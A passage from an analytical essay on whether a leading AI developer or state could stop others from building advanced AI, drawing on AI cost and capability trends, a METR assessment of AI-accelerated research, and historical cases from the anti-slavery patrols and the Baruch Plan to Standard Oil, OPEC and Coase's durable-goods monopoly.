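A lead is a matter of relative capability, but the damage a weaker party can do depends on its absolute capability. If everyone becomes a hundred times more capable, the leader is as far ahead as before, but the weakest may be able to build something very dangerous. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it hard to coerce.

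AI capability gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of producing text at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In 2025, it found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

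Suppose that building some dangerous system costs $1 billion today, that the cost falls tenfold every two years, and that each tenfold fall lets ten times as many people afford it. In six years, the cost falls to $1 million and ten possible builders become 10,000. If one in ten tries, and the dominant actor has a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one gets through rises from about 0.1 per cent to about 63 per cent. To bring that chance back to 0.1 per cent, the actor would have to miss only about one attempt in a million.

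Rules based on a fixed threshold have a similar problem. Governments have decided which models to regulate by how much computation was used to train them. Epoch AI projects that tens or hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by 2030, depending on the scenario. Inspectors who could study a handful of models closely would have to watch many more. Better algorithms would also let some models below the threshold do what only those above it could do before. Raising the threshold would reduce the inspectors' workload but leave more of the dangerous models unregulated.

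A dominant actor could respond by acting early, while only a few companies make the necessary chips and only a few projects can afford enough of them. It could let the public use advanced AI through a monitored service without releasing the models. Its surveillance would also improve as AI got cheaper. These measures might work if the dangerous technology always needed rare equipment. If an ordinary computer became enough, enforcement would require watching almost everyone, even if no state or company could challenge the actor openly.

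### Is anyone close at the end of 2026?

Public evidence suggests that the leading companies are close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, and was the closest Google had come to the top since February.

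The index is too imprecise to show a small lead. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024. Its 90 per cent confidence interval for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, was about 3 points wide, or nearly three months of progress at that rate. One developer could therefore be a month or two ahead of another even if their scores were tied.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared models on a different index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, lagged by 177 days. The gap is wider in computer security, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months. The security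 gap matters more for control than the general one, since a cyberattack is probably the quickest way to use a lead.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best view of those models. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the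 cause.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice the research effort, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, doubling the total from two units to four requires algorithms to contribute three.

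Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

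On these assumptions, a tenfold speed-up of researchers only doubles overall progress, so chips still limit what the leader can do. A rival whose staff worked at the old speed could produce as much research if it had ten times the computing power for experiments. But each advance may speed up the next. Cotra warns that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. This weakens the older case for diminishing returns but doesn't settle the matter, because the record of faster progress covers only a year and the tasks involved mostly have clear right answers.

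If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace, it would have gained about a month on its rivals every month, or a year's lead since October 2025. The public rankings show no lead close to that size. Other companies may have sped up too, or Anthropic may not have released its best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. When METR added other developers' models to its analysis, its estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

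The assessment also bears on whether a government could step in in time. Anthropic let METR see unusually sensitive data, but the public can't check much of the reasoning because the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, a power that a government has but must know when to use.

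Nobody appears close to being able to forbid others from building advanced AI. The leading companies are tied or nearly tied on public tests, and anyone can download a model about three months behind the best. In the simple model above, a three-month lead would give a tenfold advantage only if capability doubled every 27 days or faster. METR's finding matters mainly because faster research could shorten the doubling time, which would increase the advantage from a three-month lead.

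## What have leading powers managed to stop?

No company or state can currently forbid others from building advanced AI. But some states with large leads in other fields have tried to use them to end a practice or hold others back. Britain set out to end the Atlantic slave trade, and a century later it tried to stay ahead in a race to build battleships. The United States tried to keep other countries from getting the atomic bomb while it alone had one. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns kept their vassals from rearming for about 250 years.

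A leading power that fails to stop something may have lacked the means, or it may have been unwilling to spend enough money or kill enough people to succeed. The difference is easy to miss afterwards, but it matters here because advanced AI might give an actor the means without the will.

### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

In the early 1800s, Britain had the world's strongest navy and was also its leading slave trader. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) reports that British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. Parliament abolished the British trade in 1807 and freed the slaves in most of the empire in the 1830s. Foreign traders took over the business, although many people in Britain had expected other countries to follow its example, and the trade lasted until 1867.

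The Royal Navy could outfight any slave ship, but in peacetime it could not lawfully search a foreign ship without the consent of the country whose flag it flew. Britain spent decades negotiating treaties that allowed searches. Slavers switched to the flags of countries that had not agreed, often the United States, which held out until 1862. They also moved south of the equator, where most Portuguese slaving remained legal until 1830.

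Full Fact's *Royal Navy sailors died while preventing the slave trade* gives the usual figures for the navy's West Africa Squadron, which seized over 1,600 slave ships and freed 150,000 people between 1808 and 1860. This was a small part of the trade. *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) counts about 9,000 slaving voyages after 1807. All the patrolling navies together stopped fewer than a quarter of them. About 181,000 people escaped slavery in the Americas this way, while 2.8 million others landed there as slaves. That was about 6 per cent of the total, or roughly twice that excluding voyages that were still legal.

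The profits from successful voyages help explain why the slave trade survived the bans. If a slave trader had a one in four chance of capture and lost the whole investment when caught, a profit of a third of the investment on each successful voyage would be enough to break even on average (0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25). Captures also made slaves scarcer in Brazil and Cuba, which would have raised those profits.

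Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, and 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years in its campaign against the slave trade. Campaigners for a memorial to the West Africa Squadron have cited the 1.78 per cent as the cost of its patrols. The historian Alan Lester, who opposes the memorial, points out that the suppression effort itself, including diplomacy and courts, accounts for only 0.05 per cent. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up, such as slave trading (0.55 per cent) and exports to the British West Indies (0.54 per cent). The total is approximate, since the published items add up to 1.95 per cent.

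Policing the slave trade cost Britain much less than quitting it had. Even at the peak of the effort, in the mid-1840s, Britain assigned about 15 per cent of its active warships and nearly 10 per cent of its naval manpower to it.

Britain also undermined its navy's efforts to stop the slave trade. In 1846 it repealed the extra duties on foreign sugar, much of which slaves had grown, and British consumers were then helping to pay for the trade. Sugar production rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the highest level ever.

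Britain did far more to suppress the slave trade by coercing governments than by chasing ships. In June 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. Brazil began to enforce its own ban on the trade that September, and arrivals of enslaved people fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Cuba, then a Spanish colony, banned slave imports in 1867, also under British pressure.

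Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the slave trade, but Lester reports that Eltis thinks naval suppression did very little. Much of the disagreement is over who deserves credit for decisions Brazil and Cuba made under pressure. Britain probably doesn't deserve all of it, because some Brazilian leaders had their own reasons to end the trade, including a fear of slave revolts.

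Britain could impose its campaign against the slave trade only on weaker countries. Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845, whether or not their governments agreed. But when Britain claimed a right in 1841 to check ships flying the American flag, it met fierce opposition and backed down. In 1845 it had to suspend a search agreement with France because the French were angry about it. In 1858 it withdrew its patrols from Cuban waters for fear that the United States would seize the island.

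Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence mainly to domestic politics. Dissenters, Protestants outside the established Church, opposed slavery on religious grounds and often held the balance between the two main parties. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on the parliamentary votes to end the patrols. They found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols. Moral conviction and party politics probably both mattered, since committed voters had more influence when elections were close.

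Ending the slave trade did not let the people rescued from it live as they chose. Domingues da Silva and colleagues found that between 1842 and 1863 British officials sent more than 30,000 of them to work in Caribbean sugar colonies, whether or not they wanted to go.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had an even more striking lead in 1945. It alone had the atomic bomb. It had also come through the war relatively unscathed, while Europe was in ruins and the Soviet Union faced a massive reconstruction (Battle, *Atomic Cowboys*, 2026). It wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race and began by proposing an agreement.

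The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American proposal of 1946, called for an international authority to control atomic energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the authority was to be at the forefront of research, because inspectors who only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. The plan relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

The American envoy Bernard Baruch took a tougher version to the United Nations that June. His plan added automatic punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

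The Soviet Union would not give up its veto over punishment, and it objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. According to the US Department of Energy, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

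The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Suppose the two powers had the payoffs in the table for A and B, so that both would rather restrain themselves than race. The plan still required the Soviet Union to hold back while the United States had bombs, which is the worst position in the table. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have risked the same position, because the Soviet Union might have built bombs in secret.

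Americans would still have known how to make a bomb even after everyone had disarmed. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, notes that the United States would probably have won a new race to build one if the disarmament agreement had broken down.

Better terms might not have changed the result. Stalin began a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have abandoned the programme, and that Stalin understood that President Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

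By 1950 American officials had their own doubts about atomic disarmament. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy paper from April of that year, raised the possibility that the Soviet Union would accept it as a step towards attacking Western Europe with conventional forces. The United States would then have given up its most important weapon.

The United States had also tried to buy up the world's known uranium. This failed, according to the Office of Net Assessment study, because the Soviet Union had sources at home and in Czechoslovakia.

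The remaining option was force. Perkins concludes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that the philosopher publicly supported a form of preventive war. Gentile writes that the idea became widespread in the United States and influenced post-war planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. According to the Pentagon study, however, officials did not seriously consider such a war during the monopoly, probably mainly out of moral aversion.

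*NSC 68* rejects preventive war on two grounds. An atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would also find a surprise attack repugnant, and the allies the United States would need afterwards might find it even harder to justify.

There was good reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would surrender. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and only about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee set up by the military chiefs reported that atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The United States was therefore unable to win quickly as well as unwilling to try, so we can't infer from its restraint what it would have done with a thousand bombs.

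The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. A leading power that expects its advantage to last has less reason to take drastic action with it.

Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons went better after the United States lost its monopoly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise not to build the bomb and accept inspections, while five recognised nuclear states keep theirs but promise to work towards disarmament. The encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* traces the basic principles of this system to the failed proposal of 1946. The treaty was openly unequal, and Italian and Indian diplomats attacked it at the time.

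In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Gavin, in *How Dangerous?*, counts only eight states that have built the bomb since the United States did, although many others could. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fully explain why so few did, since some countries had American protection and others had little use for a bomb. The treaty also did little to limit the American and Soviet arsenals, which made up nearly all of the world's stockpile when it reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

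### Britain's naval lead before 1914

From 1889, Britain's policy was to have a fleet at least as strong as the next two largest combined, partly to discourage other countries from competing. Germany nevertheless began building a large battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than existing battleships and had ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. It made older battleships nearly obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country.

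Suppose a leader has 40 ships and builds four a year, while its rival has 20 and builds three a year. After five years, the leader would have 60 ships to its rival's 35. But if a new design made all the old ships worthless at the start of those five years, the leader would end up with only 20 useful ships to its rival's 15. The ships it had already built would no longer help it, and its advantage would depend on how fast it could build new ones.

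Launching HMS Dreadnought was not necessarily a mistake. The United States and Japan were already working on battleships with many heavy guns, so a similar ship would probably have appeared soon. Britain could build quickly, and Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal before its own dreadnoughts could use it. But Britain could not stop naval technology from advancing past the point where its existing fleet gave it the greatest advantage.

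Staying ahead of the German navy was expensive for Britain. After a public scare about German shipbuilding in 1909, the government ordered eight large ships in a single programme. Naval spending rose from a little over £30 million a year in 1906 to nearly £50 million by 1914.

Britain also sought an agreement, and sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin in 1912. Germany would not limit its fleet unless Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, then proposed that both countries stop building warships for a year, but Germany refused.

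The navy had discussed a more violent solution, modeled on Britain's 1807 attack on Copenhagen, when it seized the Danish fleet so that Napoleon could not use it. A century later, some in Britain talked of "Copenhagening" rival fleets, as the Pentagon study puts it. Admiral John Fisher, the man behind the *Dreadnought*, suggested doing this to the German fleet, and King Edward VII reportedly told him he must be mad. Britain may well have had enough ships, but the attack would have started a war with a country whose army Britain couldn't defeat alone.

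Counting battlecruisers, which were faster but more lightly armoured, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts by 1914 and Germany had 17. Germany had begun to prioritise its army in 1912. Britain kept its lead, but it spent years raising its budgets to do so.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Of the four, the Tokugawa shoguns are the best example of a ruler ending an arms race among its own subjects. Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600 and founded a government that lasted until 1868.

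In the popular account, Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Japan then chose to return to the sword. The government gathered gunsmiths in a few places, made them get permission for each order, and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin offered this as evidence that a society can give up an advanced weapon.

Historians have since cast doubt on much of this story. Lords kept arsenals of guns throughout the period. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes guns as common tools in farming villages, where people used them against animals that ate the crops. The Japanese historian Tsukamoto Manabu found domains where peasants had more guns than the samurai did. The shoguns did more to end warfare than to remove guns, and the military use of guns declined mainly because there was almost no fighting after 1638.

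The Tokugawa shogun and his direct retainers held about a quarter of Japan's farmland, measured by yield, far more than any other lord. He allowed most lords only one castle each. He also made them spend alternate years in his capital, Edo, and leave their families there as hostages. The lords had to pay for the journeys and for a second household, which left them less to spend on armies.

From the 1630s the shoguns also limited contact with foreigners, although the Dutch and Chinese still traded at Nagasaki. Japanese weapons then changed little for two centuries, while European ones improved greatly. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships, two of them steam-powered, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government signed a treaty the next year.

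The arms race inside Japan soon resumed. In the 1860s the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū bought modern foreign weapons, and in 1868 they helped overthrow the shogunate. This fits Bostrom's argument that a local power can't protect its way of life forever from outsiders who don't share its rules. But the policy lasted for ten generations, partly because Japan was far from the strongest navies.

### Does order need a leader?

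The economist Charles Kindleberger made the best-known argument that some common benefits require a dominant power. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that an open world economy needs one country to stabilise it by keeping its market open to other countries' goods in a slump, lending abroad when others stop, and supplying cash in a financial panic. Kindleberger thought the Great Depression was so deep and long partly because Britain could no longer do these things and the United States was not yet willing to.

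Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory. A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and uphold rules for others. Suppose open trade is worth 100 a year to the world and costs 20 a year to maintain. A country that gets 30 of the benefit would gain 10 even if it paid the whole cost. If ten countries each got 10, none of them would pay for it alone.

Duncan Snidal replied in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group of states can replace the leader. If order costs 20 and is worth 15 to each of two countries, either would lose by paying for it alone, but each gains 5 if they split the cost. Each can easily see whether the other is paying and stop its own payments if it isn't. Snidal also doubted that a hegemon's rule benefits everyone, since a state strong enough to provide order can make weaker states pay more for it than it is worth to them.

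Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can do much of what a leading power does to sustain cooperation. Regular meetings and agreed rules make deals easier to reach, cheating easier to spot and a reputation for cheating more damaging. Institutions are also easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the power that founded them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits these objections better than it fits Kindleberger's theory. The United States couldn't get an agreement when it alone had the bomb. It succeeded two decades later, when the Soviet Union also wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and an international agency could carry out inspections.

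The slave trade is harder to classify. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, considers treaties and the courts that enforced them central to its suppression. International courts set up under British treaties declared about 85,000 Africans free, close to half of all those rescued. Kaufmann and Pape emphasise that international law mostly protected the slavers, and that Britain worked against the norms of its time. They also suggest that partners might have weakened Britain's resolve, because each country would have asked whether it was bearing more than its share of the burden. The courts were useful once a country had signed a treaty, but Britain sometimes had to threaten or bribe countries to sign.

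### Unable or unwilling?

Kindleberger's distinction between a country that cannot act and one that will not is also useful outside economics. One way to distinguish the two is to look at what happened when the same power tried harder. The British navy was about as strong in 1849 as in 1850, but the Brazilian slave trade collapsed only after British ships entered Brazil's harbours. Britain could have stopped most of that trade earlier but was unwilling to attack a sovereign state to do it.

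Britain could have searched American-flagged ships by force, but that risked a war that might have harmed it more than the whole campaign against slavery did. It is hard to tell unwillingness from inability in such cases, because a stronger opponent makes acting riskier. Inability is clearer in the case of Japan in 1853, when the shogun's government wanted to keep the Americans out but had no guns or ships that could do so.

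Four hand-picked cases can't show how often leading powers succeed. Even if they were a random sample and two counted as successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7 and 93 per cent. The cases are also famous, so quieter successes may be missing. The Office of Net Assessment study notes that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it existed. Preventing a race early may likewise destroy the evidence that one was coming.

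The cases make it doubtful that being the strongest power is enough to stop others. Britain could regulate its own traders and coerce Brazil, and the shogun could control his vassals. But none of them, including the United States, could make a strong rival give up something it badly wanted without a war that the leader wished to avoid.

### What advanced AI might change

An actor with advanced AI could watch its rivals far more cheaply. Software that searched satellite images could have tracked nearly every slave ship in the Atlantic. If Britain had caught 90 per cent of them, each successful voyage would have needed a profit of nine times the investment just to cover the losses on the others. But the navy often knew about a slave ship and had no legal right to board it, a problem that better surveillance would not have solved.

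Surveillance might have made more difference to the Baruch Plan. *NSC 68* lists secrecy among the Soviet Union's main advantages in negotiations, and says the United States should avoid any agreement whose violations it could not detect. If each side could have seen the other's mines and reactors, both would have had less to fear from disarming in stages. But the United States would also have known how soon its nuclear monopoly would end, which might have made a preventive war more tempting.

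Force could also do less harm and carry less risk. Machines don't catch the fevers that caused most of the British deaths. If the United States had been able to disable the Soviet bomb programme without destroying cities or provoking an invasion of Europe, most of the practical case against an attack and part of the moral case would have disappeared. This assumes the rival's defences had not improved just as much.

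Better AI could also reset a contest, as the *Dreadnought* did. If a leader finds a training method that makes older models obsolete and rivals can copy it within months, its lead in those older models is worth little. The leader could try to keep the method secret, which would be harder with a battleship.

A larger change may be that the actor needs less public support. Religious voters kept British governments working against the slave trade, and American officials expected the public to recoil if the United States launched a surprise attack. An actor whose machines did the work of its soldiers and taxpayers might be able to ignore both pressures. It would be freer to use force against a rival, but nobody could make it continue a costly effort it wanted to abandon, as voters did during Britain's sixty-year campaign against the slave trade.

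## What do monopolies show about control of a market?

The shogun could punish vassals who rearmed, but he didn't share in the profits of those who obeyed. A company that buys its competitors gets their profits as well as control over them, so it gains whenever they stop harming each other. Monopolies therefore have a financial reason to end some races, though their control over a market has often been weaker than it looked.

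### One owner for one oil pool

Under the "rule of capture" in early American oil law, oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land. *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966) explains that a landowner without a well lost oil to neighbours who had one, so everyone had reason to drill. The extra wells quickly used up the underground pressure that pushes oil to the surface, leaving some of the oil trapped. Spindletop, a pool in Texas, produced about 62,500 barrels a day at its peak in October 1902. Output fell by 67 per cent within a year and 92 per cent within two.

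Suppose two drillers own the land above one pool. If both pump slowly, they recover 100 barrels and get 50 each. If only one pumps fast, the loss of pressure cuts the total to 80, of which the fast driller gets 60 and the slow one 20. If both pump fast, they recover 60, or 30 each. As with the two states in the payoff table, each driller does better by pumping fast whatever the other does, so both pump fast and together recover 40 fewer barrels than if both had pumped slowly.

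Someone who owned both plots would pump slowly and get all 100. The drillers can get the same result without selling their land if they agree to split all the oil equally, no matter who pumps it. Under that agreement, if B pumps slowly, A gets 50 by also pumping slowly but only 40 by pumping fast.

Oil companies call this unitisation. It is often hard to arrange, because owners disagree about how much of the oil lies under each plot. The economists Steven Wiggins and Gary Libecap reported in 1985 that only 38 per cent of Oklahoma's oil production and 20 per cent of Texas's came from fully unitised fields in 1975. A dominant actor could impose the shares, but many American states already let a large majority of owners force the rest to join.

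A single owner considers only harm to its own assets. Suppose the wells also bring up salty water, and dumping it in a stream saves the owner the value of 5 barrels of oil but does 20 barrels' worth of damage to farms downstream. The sole owner of the pool would dump it, just as A and B would have. A monopolist that cut production to raise prices might dump less water, but only because it pumped less oil.

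If the owner also bought the farms, it would stop damaging them. An actor that owned all the world's property would have a reason to avoid damaging any of it. But it might still ignore harm that didn't reduce its income, such as illness among people too old to work.

### New oil fields and new products

Standard Oil, the company John D. Rockefeller built, came close to owning the whole American oil-refining industry. Williamson and colleagues give its share of the country's refining capacity:

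| Year | Standard Oil's share |
|---|---|
| 1880 | 90–95% |
| 1899 | 82% |
| 1906 | 70% |
| 1911 | 64% |

Standard Oil was strongest in the late 1870s, when nearly all the oil for kerosene, then the main petroleum product, came from Pennsylvania. Drillers later found large fields in Ohio, Indiana, California, Texas and Oklahoma, where new companies could get oil without going through Standard's pipelines.

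Oil from California and the Gulf Coast was poorly suited to making kerosene but sold well as fuel. Standard produced no oil in California until 1900, when about seven other companies had already divided the state's production. It bought only about 10 per cent of the Gulf Coast's oil, and new firms such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company took much of the rest. Standard's share of fuel oil sales fell from about 85 per cent in 1899 to 31 per cent in 1906–11.

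Standard Oil kept about 75 per cent of kerosene sales, but kerosene fell from 86 per cent of the value of refined products in 1879 to 27 per cent in 1914. Gas and electricity were replacing kerosene in city lighting, while cars created a large market for gasoline.

Standard kept growing even as its share of the industry and its control over the market fell. The industry's output of refined products more than doubled between 1899 and 1909. If Standard's share of output matched its share of capacity, it refined roughly three-quarters more oil at the end of that decade than at the start.

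Most of the decline came before the Supreme Court ordered Standard's break-up in 1911, but governments had already contributed to it. Texas had brought an antitrust case against Standard's main marketing affiliate in the state, and Williamson and colleagues list the legal climate there among the reasons the company stayed out of the Gulf Coast. According to the Cato Institute, Royal Dutch and Shell entered the American market after Congress repealed a protective tariff in 1909.

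Unlike Standard Oil, a dominant actor with a government's powers could forbid others to drill, but it would still have to recognise which new fields and products threatened it. Standard's officials thought California and the middle of the country were better investments than the Gulf Coast, and they were slow to see how large the market for fuel oil would become.

### Cheating inside a cartel

Producers can also try to act as a monopoly without merging. In a cartel, they agree to limit output so that the price rises, but each member can gain by breaking the agreement.

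Suppose ten countries produce oil at no cost, and the price is 200 minus their total output. If each produces 10, the price is 100 and each earns 1,000. Their combined 10,000 is the most they can earn as a group. If one country raises its output to 11, the price falls to 99. That country then earns 1,089, a gain of 89, while the other nine lose 10 each.

If every country raised its output to 11, the price would fall to 90 and each would earn 990, only 1 per cent less than before, so a cartel can survive a moderate amount of cheating. If each country produced whatever was best for itself given the others' output, each would produce about 18 and earn about 330.

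The best-known cartel is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which has set production quotas for its members since 1982. Colgan's *The Emperor Has No Clothes* found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96 per cent of the time between 1982 and 2009. The nine main members produced 10 per cent more than their quotas on average. Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, exceeded its quota in 82 per cent of months, and Algeria in every month.

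OPEC may have expected cheating and set its quotas lower to allow for it, so Colgan also tested whether members changed production when their quotas changed. For the nine countries together, quota changes explained at most 1.8 per cent of the monthly changes in output.

He then compared how quickly OPEC members and other countries used up their reserves. Members pumped a smaller share of theirs each year, but most of the difference disappeared once he accounted for factors such as reserves per person and investment risk. Colgan concludes that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel, although Saudi Arabia may have some market power of its own.

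Colgan's results don't show that OPEC has no effect. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that Colgan had shown only that he couldn't be confident of an effect. Colgan's best estimate is that membership lowers the share of reserves pumped each year by 0.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of about 2.6 points to an increase of about 1.2. Levi also suggested that countries that choose to pump less may feel less pressure to attract investors. If so, controlling for investment risk could hide part of OPEC's effect.

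Members can also leave, as the United Arab Emirates did on 1 May 2026. DW's *Why UAE's OPEC exit is a blow to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the country was producing 3.2 to 3.6 million barrels a day under its quotas, with capacity for nearly 4.8 million. By September it was pumping 470,000 barrels a day more than its old quota allowed, according to OPEC figures in MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The state oil company disputes the data. One analyst attributed the increase mainly to the country's willingness to take risks during the war with Iran.

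When other OPEC members exceed their quotas, Saudi Arabia can sell more oil to push down the price, but this also reduces its own income. It can't fine another country or take over its wells. A dominant actor could do both, so OPEC's trouble with quotas shows more about the limits on a cartel's leading member than about the limits on such an actor.

### Competing with its own future self

A monopoly with no rivals and no cheating partners may still have trouble keeping its prices high. *Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) describes this problem for sellers of durable goods, using the example of someone who owns all the land in the United States.

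Suppose a seller can produce a durable good at no cost, and each buyer wants one. The values they place on it are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the seller could fix one price forever, it would charge 50. Half the buyers would pay, and the seller would earn 25 per potential buyer.

But after selling to everyone who values the good at 50 or more, the seller can earn the most from the remaining buyers by cutting the price to 25. A buyer who values the good at 60 gains 10 by paying 50 now, or 35 by waiting for the cut. Even a buyer who values it at 100 gains more by waiting, 75 instead of 50. Unless waiting has a downside for buyers, nobody buys at 50.

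Starting at a lower price doesn't solve the problem, because buyers will still expect further cuts. Coase conjectured that if the seller can cut prices quickly enough, its opening price will be close to its cost. The monopoly would then earn almost no profit, as if it had many competitors.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates prices for a seller with 200 chances to sell and buyers who lose 1 per cent of a purchase's value by waiting for the next chance. On the scale above, the seller opens at 11.5 instead of 50. Its profit is 23 per cent of what it would earn if it could promise never to lower its price.

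The seller is worse off because it is free to change its mind, and a ruler can have the same problem. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and brings in 150, and the ruler promises to take only 20 in tax, leaving the investor a profit of 30. Once the investor has built the factory, the ruler could take the whole 150. An investor who expects this won't build, and the ruler will collect nothing.

A dominant actor might also offer to pay states to disarm. But it would no longer need to pay them once they had destroyed their weapons, so they might refuse to disarm. Threats also depend on promises, because a state has reason to obey an order to stop racing only if it believes that obeying will spare it. If it expects the actor to seize its property anyway, it may as well keep its weapons.

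### Which remedies need a court?

Sellers can avoid the Coase problem by leasing. According to EconPort (2006), under reasonable assumptions, a monopoly earns more from renting out a durable good than from selling it. Suppose the values in the example are what people would pay for a year's use. At a rent of 50, half of them rent, which brings in 25 per potential customer. Cutting the rent to 25 would attract three-quarters of them but bring in only 18.75 per potential customer, because the existing tenants would pay less too. The owner therefore has no reason to cut the rent next year, and customers gain nothing by waiting.

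No court has to enforce this, so an actor above all courts could use the same method. It could pay states each year for holding back, or pay them in instalments as they dismantled their weapons. Neither side would have to trust the other with much at once. This works less well if the last step gives the actor everything it wanted, since it would then have no reason to make the remaining payments.

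A limited ability to act can also make a promise believable. In *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, McAfee and Wiseman (2008) consider a seller that must pay for the capacity to sell quickly, for instance by hiring and training sales agents. When only a few buyers remain, extra agents aren't worth the cost, so buyers can expect the seller not to hire more and prices to fall slowly. In their model, even a tiny cost of capacity lets the seller earn at least 29.8 per cent of the full monopoly profit.

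A dominant actor could similarly keep its army small or choose not to build a weapon. This would reassure others only if it couldn't quickly reverse that choice, which would be harder to believe of an actor whose machines could build an army in weeks.

Reputation could also help a seller keep its price high. McAfee and Wiseman describe earlier work by Ausubel and Deneckere in which a seller avoids cutting its price because a single cut would convince buyers that the price was about to collapse. Under some conditions, the seller can earn up to the full monopoly profit this way.

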